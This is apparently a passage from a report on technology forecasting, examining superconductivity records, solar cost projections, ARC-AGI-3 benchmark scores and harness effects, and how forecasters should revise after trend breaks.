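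In 2015 a group led by Mikhail Eremets reported superconductivity at about 200 kelvin in a compound of hydrogen and sulphur, at more than a million times atmospheric pressure. Physicists agree that ordinary vibrations bind the electrons in this material. Sadovskii calls the result the final rebuttal of Cohen and Anderson, and the theory he reviews shows how it is possible. When the attraction is very strong, the exponential formula no longer applies, and instead

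T = 0.182 √(λΩ²),

where Ω (omega) is the typical frequency of the vibrations, expressed as a temperature. This T keeps rising as λ rises. But λ also equals A/(MΩ²), where M is the mass of the vibrating atoms and A depends on how strongly the electrons respond to them. Substituting this for λ cancels the frequency and leaves T = 0.182 √(A/M). Niobium atoms are about 92 times as heavy as hydrogen atoms, so if everything else were equal, hydrogen would superconduct at nearly ten times the temperature. Everything else is not equal, but the formula explains why physicists looked for high temperatures in compounds rich in hydrogen.

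Forecasters also had to decide which slope to project. AI Impacts finds that the record rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the break and 5.7 kelvin a year after it. The second figure is an average of very uneven progress. The copper ceramics gained nearly 100 kelvin in seven years, passing 130 kelvin in 1993, and then progress at ordinary pressure slowed sharply. *Room-Temperature Superconductivity* calculates that if the ceramics' early growth had continued, a material usable at room temperature would have arrived in 2010, but none did. People had been right to give up the old slope, but a few years of rapid gains from one new family of materials were a poor basis for choosing another.

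### Solar power

Solar power costs kept falling on trend, and most of the experts were wrong. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams whose models link the energy system to the economy and inform international climate policy. The projected decline averaged 2.6 percent a year and was below 6 percent in every projection. Costs actually fell by 15 percent a year.

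A system that cost $1,000 in 2010 would have cost about $770 in 2020 at the average projected rate of decline and about $540 at 6 percent a year. At the actual rate, it cost about $200.

The measurement is not in doubt, and the fall in solar costs was continuous. Costs had been dropping by about 10 percent a year for decades. Ten years at 15 percent bring about as much progress as fifteen at 10 percent, so by 2020 costs were roughly five years ahead of the old trend. That lead built up gradually, and no single year came near the ten-year jump that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. Given Farmer and Lafond's figures for solar modules and thirty years of past data, a fall of this size over a decade is less than one standard deviation beyond the median forecast, which is within normal variation. Whole systems may vary less than modules do, but the outcome was much closer to the old trend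 than to the projections.

So the projections must have failed because of assumptions that made them depart from the trend. Most of the models did include a learning curve. In such a model, cheaper panels lead people to install more of them, which makes panels cheaper still. The modellers worried that this loop would produce absurdly fast growth, so they limited how quickly people could install solar power, and many also set a floor below which its cost could never fall. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors, and actual costs have repeatedly fallen below them.

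Underestimating growth would have been enough to cause most of the error. If cumulative production grows by 44 percent a year, the average growth rate of solar output over thirty years, and costs fall by 20 percent with each doubling, costs fall by about 11 percent a year. A modeller who used the same curve but expected growth of only 10 percent a year would predict a fall of 3 percent a year, close to the average projection.

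Way and colleagues ran a test much like the key one. For each of a series of past dates, they fitted a learning curve to the data available at the time, then entered the amount of solar power that people later installed. Most of the costs that followed fell within the formula's 95 percent range, and the same was true of wind power and batteries. The learning curve therefore held up, and someone who trusted it and knew how much solar power people would install could have forecast its cost reasonably well. The assumptions that failed were the growth limits and cost floors.

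People installed more solar power partly because it was getting cheaper, so an observer who is told how much they installed also learns something about the price. A good result on this test therefore can't show how much of the price drop was caused by production.

Whether the outcome was a surprise in this report's sense depends on how well founded the projections were. A 2010 forecast that simply applied the learning curve came much closer to the 2020 cost than any of the official projections. It used evidence available at the time, so others also had reason to expect a rapid decline. But nine specialist teams had considered that evidence and agreed that the decline would slow, and it would be odd to call all of them uninformed. The modellers also called their results "projections" because they meant them as scenarios. This defence is fair for any single scenario, but it is weaker for 2,905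 of them when the truth lay outside the whole range. The outcome probably surprised most specialists, although a minority had already given good reasons to expect it.

The projections still underestimate the decline when more recent costs are included. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) estimates that installed solar costs fell by 88 percent between 2010 and 2025. Even a decline of 6 percent a year would have reduced them by only 60 percent. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), the agency's latest survey, puts the cost of electricity from new solar plants at $44 per megawatt-hour, 89 percent lower than in 2010.

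But that cost did not fall in 2025, and IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025) reported a rise of 0.6 percent for 2024. A forecaster who had extended the long trend would have expected a drop of nearly a fifth over the two years. The cost of building a solar plant kept falling, by more than 10 percent in 2024 and about 6 percent in 2025, so her error does not show that learning had stopped. Dardour and colleagues explain that higher financing costs and slightly lower output per plant cancelled the savings in 2025. If she had forecast the cost of electricity, she should correct her assumptions about interest rates before changing the learning curve.

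A real slowdown may still be coming. Dardour and colleagues attribute the two-thirds drop in module prices between 2022 and 2024 mainly to a huge expansion of Chinese factories, which left manufacturers selling at close to cost. Shrinking margins can't keep lowering prices once there is hardly any margin left. IRENA expects installed costs to fall by about another 40 percent by 2035, or 5 percent a year. The forecasts that failed after 2010 also predicted that a long decline would slow, but this time the forecasters have given a reason that people can check.

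### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation publishes ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. People can solve all of the games. According to the April 2026 revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the best score when the benchmark was released in March was 0.50 percent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July the foundation reported 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5. In September it reported 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

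It also reported 99.9 percent for the same model on the same day. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that shows a model the state of the game and passes back its moves. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that had features OpenAI designed to manage how much of the earlier game the model keeps in view. Comparing 0.50 percent with 99.9 percent would therefore count the effect of a software change as an improvement in the model.

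The change of harness accounts for 37 of the 99 percentage points between the two scores, but its share is larger if we use odds. The odds of success are about 1 to 199 at a score of 0.50 percent, 1.7 to 1 at 62.7 percent, and 999 to 1 at 99.9 percent. The better models therefore multiplied the odds by about 330, and the better harness multiplied them by almost 600. Neither scale is the correct one, so it is safest to report the scores from the two harnesses separately.

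Even the like-for-like rise from 0.50 to 62.7 percent can't be called a discontinuity, because the benchmark was new in March and had no past rate of progress to extend. The two earlier versions of the test give some idea of what to expect. On ARC-AGI-2, the best models went from low single figures when it came out in March 2025 to more than 50 percent by December. An observer who knew this might have expected scores on ARC-AGI-3 to rise as quickly. She might also have reasoned that the designers had built the new games to defeat the methods that had worked on the old puzzles, and expected the test to stay hard for years.

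To tell which of these was the informed expectation, we would need a forecast from the spring of 2026 that gave probabilities for the score on the standard harness by September. A forecast from August would be much less useful, since Opus 5 had already reached 30 percent by then. The scores don't show what people expected, and a reader who remembers thinking in March that they would rise quickly may be misremembering, as Fischhoff's students did. Until someone finds such a forecast, we should not say whether the result was a surprise.

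The cause is equally unclear. Developers may have trained their models on similar games once the benchmark was public, or increased their training budgets. Either would be a change of inputs. If an observer who knew about the training could have predicted the score of 62.7 percent, the result would show that developers can quickly improve their models on a kind of task they choose to work on. If not, it would suggest that the models had become better at learning unfamiliar tasks in general. Outsiders can't yet tell which is true, because companies seldom publish what they train on.

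### Trend breaks and surprises

A table of the cases separates what happened to the metric from what knowledgeable people had expected. The chip example is Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast.

| | Informed people were surprised | Informed people were not surprised |
|---|---|---|
| The trend broke | High-temperature superconductors, 1986–87 | Nuclear weapons, 1945 (insiders) |
| The trend continued | Solar costs, 2010–20 (most energy modellers) | Components per chip, 1965–75 |

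ARC-AGI-3 has no place in the table, because we know neither what its trend was nor what informed people expected.

A technology can also move from one cell to another. In the winter of 1938–39, nuclear energy belonged in the same cell as solar power, because fission had astonished physicists but the trend in explosives had not yet broken. Anyone who fills in such a table has to state the date and the observer as well as the technology.

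The table also shows why looking for discontinuities is a poor substitute for diagnosing which assumption failed. A researcher who looked only for jumps would find the superconductors and the bomb but miss the solar projections, whose errors affected climate policy for a decade.

### What to revise

Suppose a cost has been falling by 10 percent a year and is now $100. A forecaster expects $90 next year and $81 the year after, but next year's figure is $60. If the $60 is a measurement error, she should keep her forecast of $81. If it reflects a one-time drop and the cost will go back to falling by 10 percent a year, she should forecast $54. If the cost will now fall by 40 percent every year, she should forecast $36. These forecasts are so far apart that one more year of data will probably show which is closest, and until then she should report more than one.

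A miss caused by normal variation requires the smallest change. The forecaster keeps her view of the causes and usually starts the next forecast from the new level, as Farmer and Lafond do. If such misses happen more often than she expected, she should widen her forecast ranges.

After a quantity shifts to a new level, the main danger is that forecasts don't adjust at all. Many economic models assume that a quantity will return to its old average, and they can go on predicting a recovery for years after the average has changed. Hendry and Mizon tested a simple remedy on Japan's exports, which fell by more than 70 percent in a year during the financial crisis. A model fitted to data up to June 2008 repeatedly forecast too high during the fall and too low during the recovery. The remedy was a rule that takes the latest figure and adds 95 percent of the latest change. It uses no theory of exports,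 but its typical error was about a fifth smaller than the model's (0.098 against 0.124), because it adjusted as soon as the data changed. However, it overshot whenever exports changed direction.

This kind of rule is useful for the first few forecasts after a break, while nobody understands the cause. It would have worked badly for superconductors in the long run by carrying the huge gains of 1987 forward. A forecaster needs several observations, and preferably an explanation, before relying on a change of slope.

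If a forecast failed because its inputs were wrong, the forecaster should revise the inputs and keep the assumed relationship between inputs and outcome. Energy modellers, for example, could have kept their learning curves after 2020 and raised their estimates of how much solar power people would install. The forecaster should also ask why she misjudged the inputs, since the same mistake may affect her other forecasts. Modellers who had limited the growth of solar power in their models had often done the same for wind and batteries.

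If a supposed limit was wrong, the forecaster should remove it and check where else she has used it. The limit is then no longer a reason to expect progress to stop, but progress may still slow, as it did in copper ceramics after 1993.

A forecaster has the most work to do when the assumed mechanism has failed. Her past errors came from a period when the old mechanism applied, so they are no longer a good guide to future ones, and she should use much wider ranges than her records suggest. She should also keep considering more than one explanation. Physicists in 1987 had good grounds for thinking that the copper ceramics used a new mechanism, but much weaker grounds for still believing that the old one could not work above 40 kelvin. Almost thirty years later, experiments first showed that it could.
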